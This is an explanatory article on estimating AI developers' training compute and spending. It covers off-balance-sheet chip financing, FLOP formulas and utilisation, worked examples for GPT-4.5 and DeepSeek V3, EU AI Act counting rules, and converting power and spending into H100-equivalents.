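# Estimating AI training compute and spending when part of it sits in other companies' accounts

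## What is counted, and how it goes missing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations), that chips carry out to train an AI model. Forecasters of AI progress extrapolate from it, and from the chips and money behind it, because more compute has so far gone together with more capable models. Developers publish few of these figures, so researchers estimate them from company accounts, electricity capacity, chip sales and press reports. This is difficult mainly because the largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the equipment they use. Cloud companies, investors and companies set up for the purpose buy it and record the purchases in their own accounts.

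In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, arranged to use new chips without buying them. A special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, will buy accelerators and networking equipment from the chip designer Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. According to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will provide $63 billion of financing, about $43.5 billion of it as senior debt, which is repaid first. Broadcom is providing a backstop, a promise to bear part of the lenders' loss. Deliveries of the equipment begin in 2027.

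The entries below show roughly whose accounts the $63 billion would appear in under ordinary accounting practice, in which year, and under what name. The terms of the contract could change some of them.

| Company | What it records | When |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle | Chips, as capital expenditure; loans, as debt | From the first deliveries in 2027 |
| The lenders | Loans, as assets | As the vehicle draws the money |
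| Broadcom | Chip sales, as revenue; the backstop, largely in the notes | Sales on delivery; the backstop from signing |
| Anthropic | A future obligation in the notes; later a lease liability and a cost of computing | Liability and cost from handover, over the life of the lease |

Contracts like this are off-book arrangements, in which spending or computing done for a developer is recorded by another company, recorded later, or not published. Calling a deal off-book does not mean it is illegal or concealed, and the companies announced this one themselves.

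The table depends on the difference between capital expenditure, money spent on assets that last for years, and operating expense, the cost of running a business in the current period. An earlier deal of the same type has simpler numbers. In June, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion transaction with Broadcom and Blackstone for more than one gigawatt of chips. If Anthropic leases them for five years and pays evenly, it spends $7 billion a year before interest, while the vehicle records $35 billion at the start. Both figures are correct, but an analyst who adds them counts $42 billion in the first year for $35 billion of equipment.

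### The quantities and their units

Training compute is counted for a single model. The final training run produces the model that the developer releases. Research compute is broader and includes experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Inference means running a trained model, for customers or for the developer's own staff. All of these use the same stock of chips, so the size of the stock does not determine the size of any one run.

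Chips differ in speed, so estimators convert them to a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion such operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 peaks at 1,299 trillion, or about 0.66 H100e. Real workloads reach only part of these speeds. A developer running 100,000 H100e for 90 days at 30 per cent of peak would use about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A 30-day run at the same rate would use a third of that, but the developer's chip count would be the same.

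Power draw is another measure of the stock. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power, which is the peak draw of the computing equipment without cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI gives a 10 per cent chance that the figure covers whole buildings, in which case the computing equipment draws only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts.

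When a company's spending is growing fast, its total for a year can be far from its annual rate of spending at the start or end of that year. The run rate is the rate of spending at a given moment, expressed as an amount per year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending followed a smooth exponential curve through those two totals, the run rate at the end of 2024 was about $4 billion, well above the 2024 total. The figure would be lower if growth was concentrated later in 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate is $3.6 billion.

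Revenue is also reported as a run rate, which is easy to misread. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the start of 2026 and $30 billion three months later. The half-year and second-quarter figures in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, an account of Anthropic's IPO prospectus, imply that it took in about $4.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter. The two sources are consistent, since a run rate that grows from $9 billion to $30 billion at a constant percentage rate yields about $4.4 billion over a quarter.

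Money promised for later years is larger still, and a much less certain guide to computing. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy future services, often payable whether or not the buyer uses them. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes Anthropic's draft prospectus on its agreement with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." A lease gives the tenant the right to use a particular asset for a period in return for rent. The lease does not commence until the owner hands over the asset, and until then the tenant carries no liability for it on its balance sheet.

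The totals depend heavily on which commitments an analyst includes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at about $265.6 billion in mid-2026, excluding equipment leases. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for long-term commitments and leases together, about half of it due through 2030. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. At that half-year's pace, spending $900.9 billion would take about fifty years. Nobody expects the pace to hold, and some of the contracts allow Anthropic to leave early, so the total isn't a forecast of any one year's spending.

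Output means revenue or tokens, the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Revenue and tokens need not move together, because many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token and others pay a fixed monthly price. Neither one follows spending on computing. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold while its compute and infrastructure costs rose 3.8-fold. A forecaster who used revenue growth to estimate compute growth would have been too high by a factor of more than three within a year.

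### Owner, renter and user

A chip's owner holds title to it and records its purchase. A renter pays for capacity over a period, and the user decides what the chip computes. In the June transaction, the vehicle owns the chips, and Anthropic rents and uses them. Another company, Fluidstack, operates the sites where the chips run, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*.

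One company can also rent chips that another uses. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, leases computing equipment from the investment firm Valor for about $20.2 billion, as SpaceWar reports, and rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If both contracts covered the same chips, Valor would own them, SpaceX would rent them and Anthropic would use them.

Compute can be counted by owner or by user, and a company's two totals can differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned roughly five million H100e at the end of 2025, but Google directs about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic. OpenAI owned almost none of the 1.7 million H100e it used. Adding owner counts to user counts includes some compute twice. For example, xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100e, appears under SpaceX in a table of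 owners and, since the 2026 rental, under Anthropic in a table of users.

### Five kinds of gap

A flow can go missing because a company records it later than the estimator assumes. Anthropic signed for the $63 billion of Broadcom equipment in 2026 but recognises computing costs as capacity becomes available, so nothing from this lease enters its expenses before 2027. Extrapolating from its 2026 expenses will therefore underestimate its 2027 spending. Timing can also make an estimate too high. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but only some 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Treating everything sold as running would overstate the working stock by between a quarter and two-thirds.

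In an entity gap, the record is in another company's books. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an analyst's newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, traced the debt of a vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic to the filings of four other companies. The debt was about $35 billion. Estimates of total AI investment can miss purchases by independent vehicles like this one, because forecasters often add up only the capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies.

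Category gaps can arise within a single company's accounts. Anthropic divides its computing costs among cost of revenue, research and development, and sales and marketing. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, but recorded only $2.38 billion of that, or 27 per cent, under cost of revenue, which an outsider might take for the computing bill. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost of shared machines, so estimates of research compute depend on a split that outsiders cannot check.

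Compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic include different things. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to the models, an arrangement known as partner-hosted inference. OpenAI cannot reassign those machines to research, and the gigawatts it discloses probably exclude them. As a high estimate, Epoch AI puts them at 25 per cent of OpenAI's own fleet, which would be about 435,000 H100e at the end of 2025; four months earlier it had allowed for as much as 50 per cent. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the computing behind the Claude services that cloud companies sell, and Epoch AI includes it in Anthropic's total. Ranking the two developers by compute therefore favours Anthropic, because its total covers more of the computing used to serve its models.

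Some figures are never published. Anthropic lists its chip suppliers in the prospectus but doesn't say how many gigawatts it has or what share each type of chip makes up. Epoch AI had to start its estimate for the end of 2025 from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, and the range Epoch AI allows around it, from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, carries over into the estimate of Anthropic's chips. Other figures appear in some documents but not in others. Cape Fear Advisors found a $6.8 billion contract between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave in a CoreWeave press release but in none of CoreWeave's filings with the US market regulator.

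One contract can create several gaps at once, and each kind needs a different remedy. A timing gap closes as time passes. The estimator can close an entity gap by searching the filings of the counterparties, which are the suppliers, landlords, lenders and others on the other side of the contract. Searching can't settle a question of scope, so the estimator has to choose a definition and apply it to every developer.

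### Missing debt and missing computing

Much of the public concern about these arrangements is about borrowing. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (Bank for International Settlements, 2026) uses the term "shadow borrowing" for obligations that resemble debt but sit largely outside corporate balance sheets. The large technology companies typically take a minority stake in a vehicle and commit to long leases or purchases of capacity, which replaces upfront spending with operating expenses over many years. The resulting risks are financial, such as a vehicle that cannot refinance its loans or a guarantor that has to pay.

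Debt can be missing from a balance sheet without any computing being missing from an estimate. Google has guaranteed leases for data centres that former cryptocurrency miners are building. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant defaulted, but shows only $815 million of this as a liability. The gap of about $43 billion matters to a credit analyst, but it doesn't change a count of chips, because the machines in those buildings draw the same power whoever guarantees the rent.

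Whether an estimate misses computing depends on its method. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts cover the data centres it uses, regardless of who borrowed to build them. Chip sales also include chips bought by financing vehicles. A sum of the cloud companies' capital expenditure leaves those purchases out, so the financing structure matters a great deal for that method. Computing can also go missing when OpenAI has no hidden debt. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on machines Microsoft has paid for, the computing is absent from OpenAI's figures.

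The growth rate usually matters more to forecasters than the level. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, close to the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI gives for the training compute of frontier language models, though Epoch AI's trend includes little data on closed models after early 2025. Over three years, a quantity grows 64-fold if it quadruples each year and 27-fold if it triples. A forecaster who assumes fourfold yearly growth when the true rate is threefold therefore overestimates the quantity after three years by a factor of 2.4, and expects it to reach the 64-fold level about nine months too early. A data source that records a changing share of the total can produce an error of this size.

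Whether developers' computing stock triples or quadruples each year also determines when their growth reaches a ceiling. Epoch AI considers two developers that together hold 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and quadruple their stock each year while the world total triples. Within five years they hold about 80 per cent, and after that they can grow little faster than the world supply. If their stock were actually tripling each year, their share would stay at 20 per cent.

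## Estimating one training run and the research around it

A developer's stock of chips does not determine the size of any one training run, so estimators work out each run's size separately, either from the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

### Operations from the model and its data

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, the total is therefore

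training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this calculation to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and get 7.5 × 10²² operations. Every pass over the same data adds to the count of training tokens. Another model in the guidelines made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so it had about 10 trillion training tokens. An estimate based on the size of the dataset alone would have been too low by a factor of 164.

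Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

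The method needs only two numbers, the count of active parameters and the count of training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public, but developers of closed models usually publish neither number. The formula leaves out the computation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, which is minor for short texts and grows with their length. It also leaves out any computing outside the passes over the training data, such as generating that data.

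### Operations from the hardware

The other estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation.

An estimator needs the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The number format matters because chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

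DeepSeek published enough to compare the two methods. It reported 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, so the count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ implies a utilisation of 33 per cent. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit, and measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only 17 per cent. Each percentage is correct for its own peak, but applying the 33 per cent to the 8-bit peak would double the estimate.

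Utilisation is usually the weakest input. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, but it had estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what drives the growth of training compute. Recent runs have fallen both above and below that range. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a small European model, gives an average of 21 per cent in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 8 to 14 per cent in later stages. An outsider who assumed 40 per cent would have estimated almost twice the reported 5.7 × 10²² operations.

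*Thomson* (2026) describes the opposite error. Using a separate utilisation for each stage, it counts 4.6 × 10²³ operations for one model, 2.2 times higher than a flat 30 per cent would have given. Most of the difference comes from a stage with a utilisation of 85 per cent. That is so far above the usual range that it may be a measure of how busy the chips were, and busy chips can still do much less arithmetic than their peak speed allows.

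Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model and data where it can. It grades an estimate "confident" if the 90 per cent interval extends a factor of 3 either way, "likely" if it extends a factor of 10, and "speculative" if it extends a factor of 31. It grades a hardware estimate "confident" when only the utilisation is unknown, but its GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because even the chips and the duration come from second-hand reports.

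### GPT-4.5 as a worked example

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without publishing its parameters or its training data. Epoch AI estimated its cost from the hardware, using satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, an outside estimate of the chips there, and a probable training period of May to September.

| Input | 10th percentile | Geometric midpoint | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
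| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low value times the high value, and it suits estimates that could be too high or too low by some factor. Multiplying the midpoints of chips and days by 24 hours gives about 185 million chip-hours. At $2.12 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $390 million. That rate is a general market price, so the total is what a typical renter would have paid. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have set a different price.

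To put a range around the $390 million, suppose that the three inputs vary independently and that each follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The high values exceed the midpoints by factors of 1.58 for chips, 1.35 for days and 1.41 for price, which have natural logarithms of 0.458, 0.303 and 0.347. The square root of the sum of the squares of these logarithms is 0.650, which corresponds to a combined factor of 1.91. Dividing and multiplying $390 million by 1.91 gives a range from about $205 million to $750 million.

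The common shortcut of multiplying the three low values together and then the three high ones gives $130 million to $1.19 billion, which is too wide for a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Each end assumes that all three inputs are extreme in the same direction. If the inputs are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding its high value, the chance that all three do is one in a thousand. Under the lognormal assumption, the range covers about 97 per cent of the probability instead of 80 per cent.

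Treating the inputs as independent is an assumption. More chips can do the same work in fewer days, so the two may be negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 between them would narrow the range to about $230 million to $670 million. The shortcut would be right only if all three inputs were perfectly positively correlated.

Converting chip-hours to operations requires an estimate of utilisation but not of price. At 30 per cent of the 16-bit peak, 185 million chip-hours yield about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Uncertainty about the number of chips and days alone gives a range of 1.1 to 3.4 × 10²⁶. At 50 per cent utilisation, the central figure would be 3.3 × 10²⁶.

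Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in a table of large models, apparently because it inferred that figure from benchmark scores. This third method fits a curve of scores against compute for models of known size, then reads off the compute that matches a new model's score. When Epoch AI tested it on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The threefold gap between this figure and the hardware estimate is within that range. But the lower figure fits the midpoint chip-hours only if utilisation was about 10 per cent. The chip count could also be too low, since it describes one site. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that the compute was not available in one cluster, so OpenAI had to train across several.

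### Final runs as a share of research compute

Even if the $390 million figure were exact, we could infer little from it about OpenAI's total spending on research compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI analysts Denain and Wu (2026) compare final runs with total research compute at three companies.

| Company | Research compute | Spending period | Models matched to it | Share of final runs |
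|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Released from spring 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Released in 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Released from October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total is based on press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortised (spread) over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and $5 billion in all. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion, and final runs would make up about 7 per cent of it.

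The prospectuses of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, state what they spent on research computing. Denain and Wu estimated the operations used to train each released model, then reversed the hardware formula to get the cost. They divided operations by peak speed and utilisation to get chip-hours, and multiplied those by price. They assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. To get a range, they drew 50,000 random combinations, using the same utilisation and price for every model within a draw. This is sensible because a mistake about the market price would affect all the models in the same direction and would not average out.

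These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. Z.ai's share is too high because its total covers only fees to outside computing suppliers, not research on its own machines. MiniMax's total may also be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025 alone, almost the same as Denain and Wu's figure for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right and spending ran at the same pace in the previous quarter, MiniMax's share would be about 17 per cent.

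The choice of period matters most when spending is growing fast. By the same breakdown, Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025, which leaves only about $33 million for the half-year before. Moving the window three months earlier or later would greatly change the research spending that the cost of final runs is divided by.

Applying one of these shares to a developer that has disclosed nothing gives an uncertain estimate. Dividing a $390 million final run by the three shares gives total research compute of between $1.7 billion and $4.1 billion. The true share also depends on how much of the work is new. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the training logs of Kyutai, a French laboratory, for its speech model Moshi. Final training took less than 4 per cent of the chip-hours, while failed runs and debugging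 took almost 14 per cent. The whole effort took 6.5 times as much compute as the final run for the conventional language model inside Moshi, and about 40 times as much for the main speech model, which had few precedents. These are measurements, but they come from a single project far smaller than anything at OpenAI.

A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, because it can learn from them what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that idea and Z.ai's share does not, but Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

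The share also changes over time. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI's final training run shrank between those two models, while its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. An estimate of OpenAI's spending based on its final runs would have shown a fall instead of a rise. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues 36 published innovations and finds that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grows about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the number used in the largest training runs. The paper doesn't measure how many experiments developers run, so it can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

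Developers probably know how much computing they devote to each use, which outsiders cannot work out from spending. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues that developers track computing closely for cost control and planning, and proposes that they report it by use, from pre-training to internal inference.

### Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation

The factor of six in the first formula applies when a model reads each token once and learns from it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes six more. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and learns from a quarter of them. Writing takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and learning takes 1.5 × 10²⁴.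 An estimator who knew only about the 2.5 trillion tokens used for learning would count less than half of the total.

Chips also work less efficiently while a model is generating text. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text but 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, and the difference would matter a good deal for models with long reinforcement learning stages. If utilisation is 10 per cent for reinforcement learning and 30 per cent for pre-training, a reinforcement learning stage with a third of the run's operations takes 60 per cent of its chip-hours. A cost estimate that applies the pre-training utilisation to the whole run will then be too low.

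Until late 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in everything afterwards, so including the later stages changed an estimate only slightly. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training, one of those later stages, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. That pace could not last long, because reasoning training would soon have used the whole compute budget, but it was enough to make pre-training alone a poor estimate of the total.

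Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, adds computing that may take place at another company. The same article estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took computing equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a developer buys such text through another company's paid service, the seller records the computing as inference for a customer, and the buyer records a bill. An estimate based on the buyer's chip-hours or training tokens therefore omits the operations that produced the text.

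In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The total effort includes training both models and running the teacher to produce examples, but published counts often include only the student. When the teacher belongs to someone else, the missing operations can be few and still matter greatly. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If, for illustration, each exchange had 2,000 tokens and Claude had 100 billion active parameters, producing them took about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a tiny fraction of a large training run. MiniMax would have gained access to the results of Anthropic's training, but no sensible rule could assign a definite part of that training to MiniMax's model.

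### What the EU rules count

Developers need to define training compute before they can report it, and the European Union's AI Act gives them a legal reason to do so. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines ask developers to count, as a general rule, all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that is not public. This includes the compute used to generate discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The guidelines make no exception for data that another company generated, although the buyer may not know how much its supplier discarded.

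The guidelines leave out several uses of computing that are usually counted as research compute. Developers need not count exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, evaluations, or the training of separate reward models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the training of a teacher model they distill from. But a developer that starts from another model's weights must include the computing that produced those weights. For example, Llama 3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A developer that built on its weights would have to count all of those operations, while one that distilled from it could leave them out.

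Developers may use either formula, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. They must count every operation equally, whatever the number format. For models below the systemic-risk level, the definition covers only computing that directly updates the parameters. Epoch AI's database includes pre-training and later training but leaves out synthetic data, so its figure for a model can differ from the legal one even when both are right. This difference does not affect GPT-4.5's classification, because even the benchmark-based estimate is six times the threshold.

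### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute over training costs arose from a difference in scope. In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek estimated V3's training cost at $5.6 million by multiplying 2.79 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek clearly stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, but in the following weeks many commentators compared the figure with the billions that American developers spend in a year.

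SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips. The estimate relies on outside evidence that DeepSeek has not confirmed. It is also not comparable with the $5.6 million for the final run, because it covers equipment that lasts for years and serves many projects. It therefore does not show that DeepSeek misreported that run, and the reported chip-hours are plausible because they imply an ordinary rate of utilisation.

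It is fairer to compare one final run with another. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". On that basis DeepSeek's run was cheaper by a factor of perhaps four to eight, which is a notable saving but far smaller than the factor of several hundred that the headlines implied. DeepSeek has not published its total research compute for the period, so nobody can calculate a share for V3 like those for MiniMax and Z.ai.

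### What developers publish about 2026 models

Outsiders can often still count an open model's training operations from its parameters and training data. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents for 41 open releases or groups of releases, with a cutoff at the end of August 2026. The size of the training data was disclosed for 37 of them, and the parameter count can be found from the weights. Only two met the full requirements for reporting the compute of the final run. The standard was strict, and some developers who failed it had published chip-hours without saying which stages they covered. Disclosure is also not improving steadily. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 points out of 24 to 3 over its sequence of releases, and across all model families, releases lost credit on compute questions ten times and gained it six times.

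Some small developers do publish full counts. *EngGPT2* and *Thomson* both break their compute down by stage and discuss it in relation to the AI Act, and the larger model's compute is less than a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. Developers above the threshold must notify the Commission, which has been able to fine them since August 2026. The information they give it is subject to confidentiality rules, so a figure they are legally required to calculate may not become public.

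Information about the largest closed models is scarcer. In July 2026 the largest known run in Epoch AI's index was still Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, although developers' computing capacity had grown severalfold since then. Developers have probably done larger runs that outsiders can't estimate, so the newest part of the long-run trend is probably missing its largest models.

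## Estimating a developer's total compute from spending and power

Outsiders can often estimate how many chips a developer has in total without knowing anything about its latest training run, because chips use electricity and cost money, and developers tell their investors about both. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a method that converts such figures into H100e for five American developers. Its estimates cover all the chips a developer can use for research, training and inference, including chips that are sometimes idle.

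### OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity for several years running. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by its finance chief (Friar, 2026), gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 gigawatts could put each figure off by up to 50 megawatts, which is a quarter of the 2023 figure but less than 3 per cent of the 2025 one. OpenAI's capacity could therefore have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024, and between 2.8-fold and 3.5-fold in 2025.

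Epoch AI allows a 10 per cent chance that the 1.9 gigawatts cover whole buildings, so in a tenth of its simulated cases it divides the figure by between 1.1 and 1.7, the ratio of a building's total power to that of its computing equipment. It also multiplies the figure by between 0.9 and 1.2, in case OpenAI's total is wrong. The median result is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, slightly above the published figure, with a 90 per cent interval from 1,441 to 2,291 megawatts.

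How much computing a megawatt supports depends on the type of chip. For the Nvidia chips in the table below, the power per chip is the server's draw divided by its number of chips, plus 14 per cent for other computing equipment.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 (Hopper generation) | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 688 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,211 |
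| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 754 |

OpenAI has not published which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matches what Nvidia sold, which is reasonable for 2025, when OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips. OpenAI reportedly rents on long contracts, so older chips stay in its stock. These assumptions imply about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip at the end of 2025. That combination draws 4,240 watts and supplies 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million H100e. The full model also includes older, less efficient A100 chips, and its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

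The deployment lag, the time between the sale of a chip and its first use, affects this estimate only through the mix of chips. Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If installation took two quarters instead of half a quarter, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Hoppers, so the same electricity supported less computing. Uncertainty about the lag alone gives a range from 17 per cent below the central value to 16 per cent above it.

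Newer chips also explain why OpenAI's computing grew faster than its power. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, its power grew 3.2-fold, while its estimated computing stock grew 4.5-fold, from 384,000 H100e to 1.74 million. An analyst who assumed that computing grew in proportion to power would have missed about a third of the final stock.

### From annual spending to a year-end rate

Spending figures usually cover a whole year, so the estimator needs the run rate at the end of the year to convert them into the stock of chips at that moment.

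Let r be the annual rate of spending at the boundary between two years, and suppose that spending grows smoothly by a factor of g a year. At t years from the boundary the rate is r × gᵗ. Adding up this rate over the year before the boundary gives a total of S1 = r × (1 − 1/g) / ln g, and over the year after it a total of S2 = r × (g − 1) / ln g. The ratio S2/S1 equals g, so the two annual totals are enough to find the rate:

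r = S1 × ln g / (1 − 1/g).

Anthropic's reported $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025 give a growth factor g of 2.72. The natural logarithm of g is 1.00 and 1 − 1/g is 0.632, which gives a rate of $2.5 billion × 1.00 / 0.632, or $3.96 billion a year, at the end of 2024.

Growth may not have been smooth, so Epoch AI multiplies the logarithm of growth within 2025 by a factor with a median of 1.16 and a 90 per cent range from 0.9 to 1.5. A factor above 1 makes the 2025 curve steeper, so it must start lower for the year's spending to still total $6.8 billion. With k = 1.16 × ln g, the starting rate is S2 × k / (eᵏ − 1), or $3.6 billion.

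The last step is to divide annual spending by the price of renting one H100e for a year. Epoch AI uses a median of $1.95 an hour. One-year rentals of an H100 fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, and Anthropic probably paid less because it signed longer contracts and used cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google, though its bill may include costs other than chips. At $1.95 an hour for 8,760 hours, one H100e costs about $17,100 a year, so $3.6 billion a year pays for roughly 209,000 of them.

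The 90 per cent interval runs from 145,000 to 298,000. The run rate and the price are each uncertain by a factor of about 1.28 either way. If their errors are independent, the combined factor is 1.43, which matches the published interval almost exactly. Learning the price Anthropic paid would therefore improve the estimate as much as learning its exact run rate. The run rate is uncertain partly because outsiders don't know when in 2025 the spending grew, and partly because Epoch AI allows for an error of about 20 per cent in each reported annual total.

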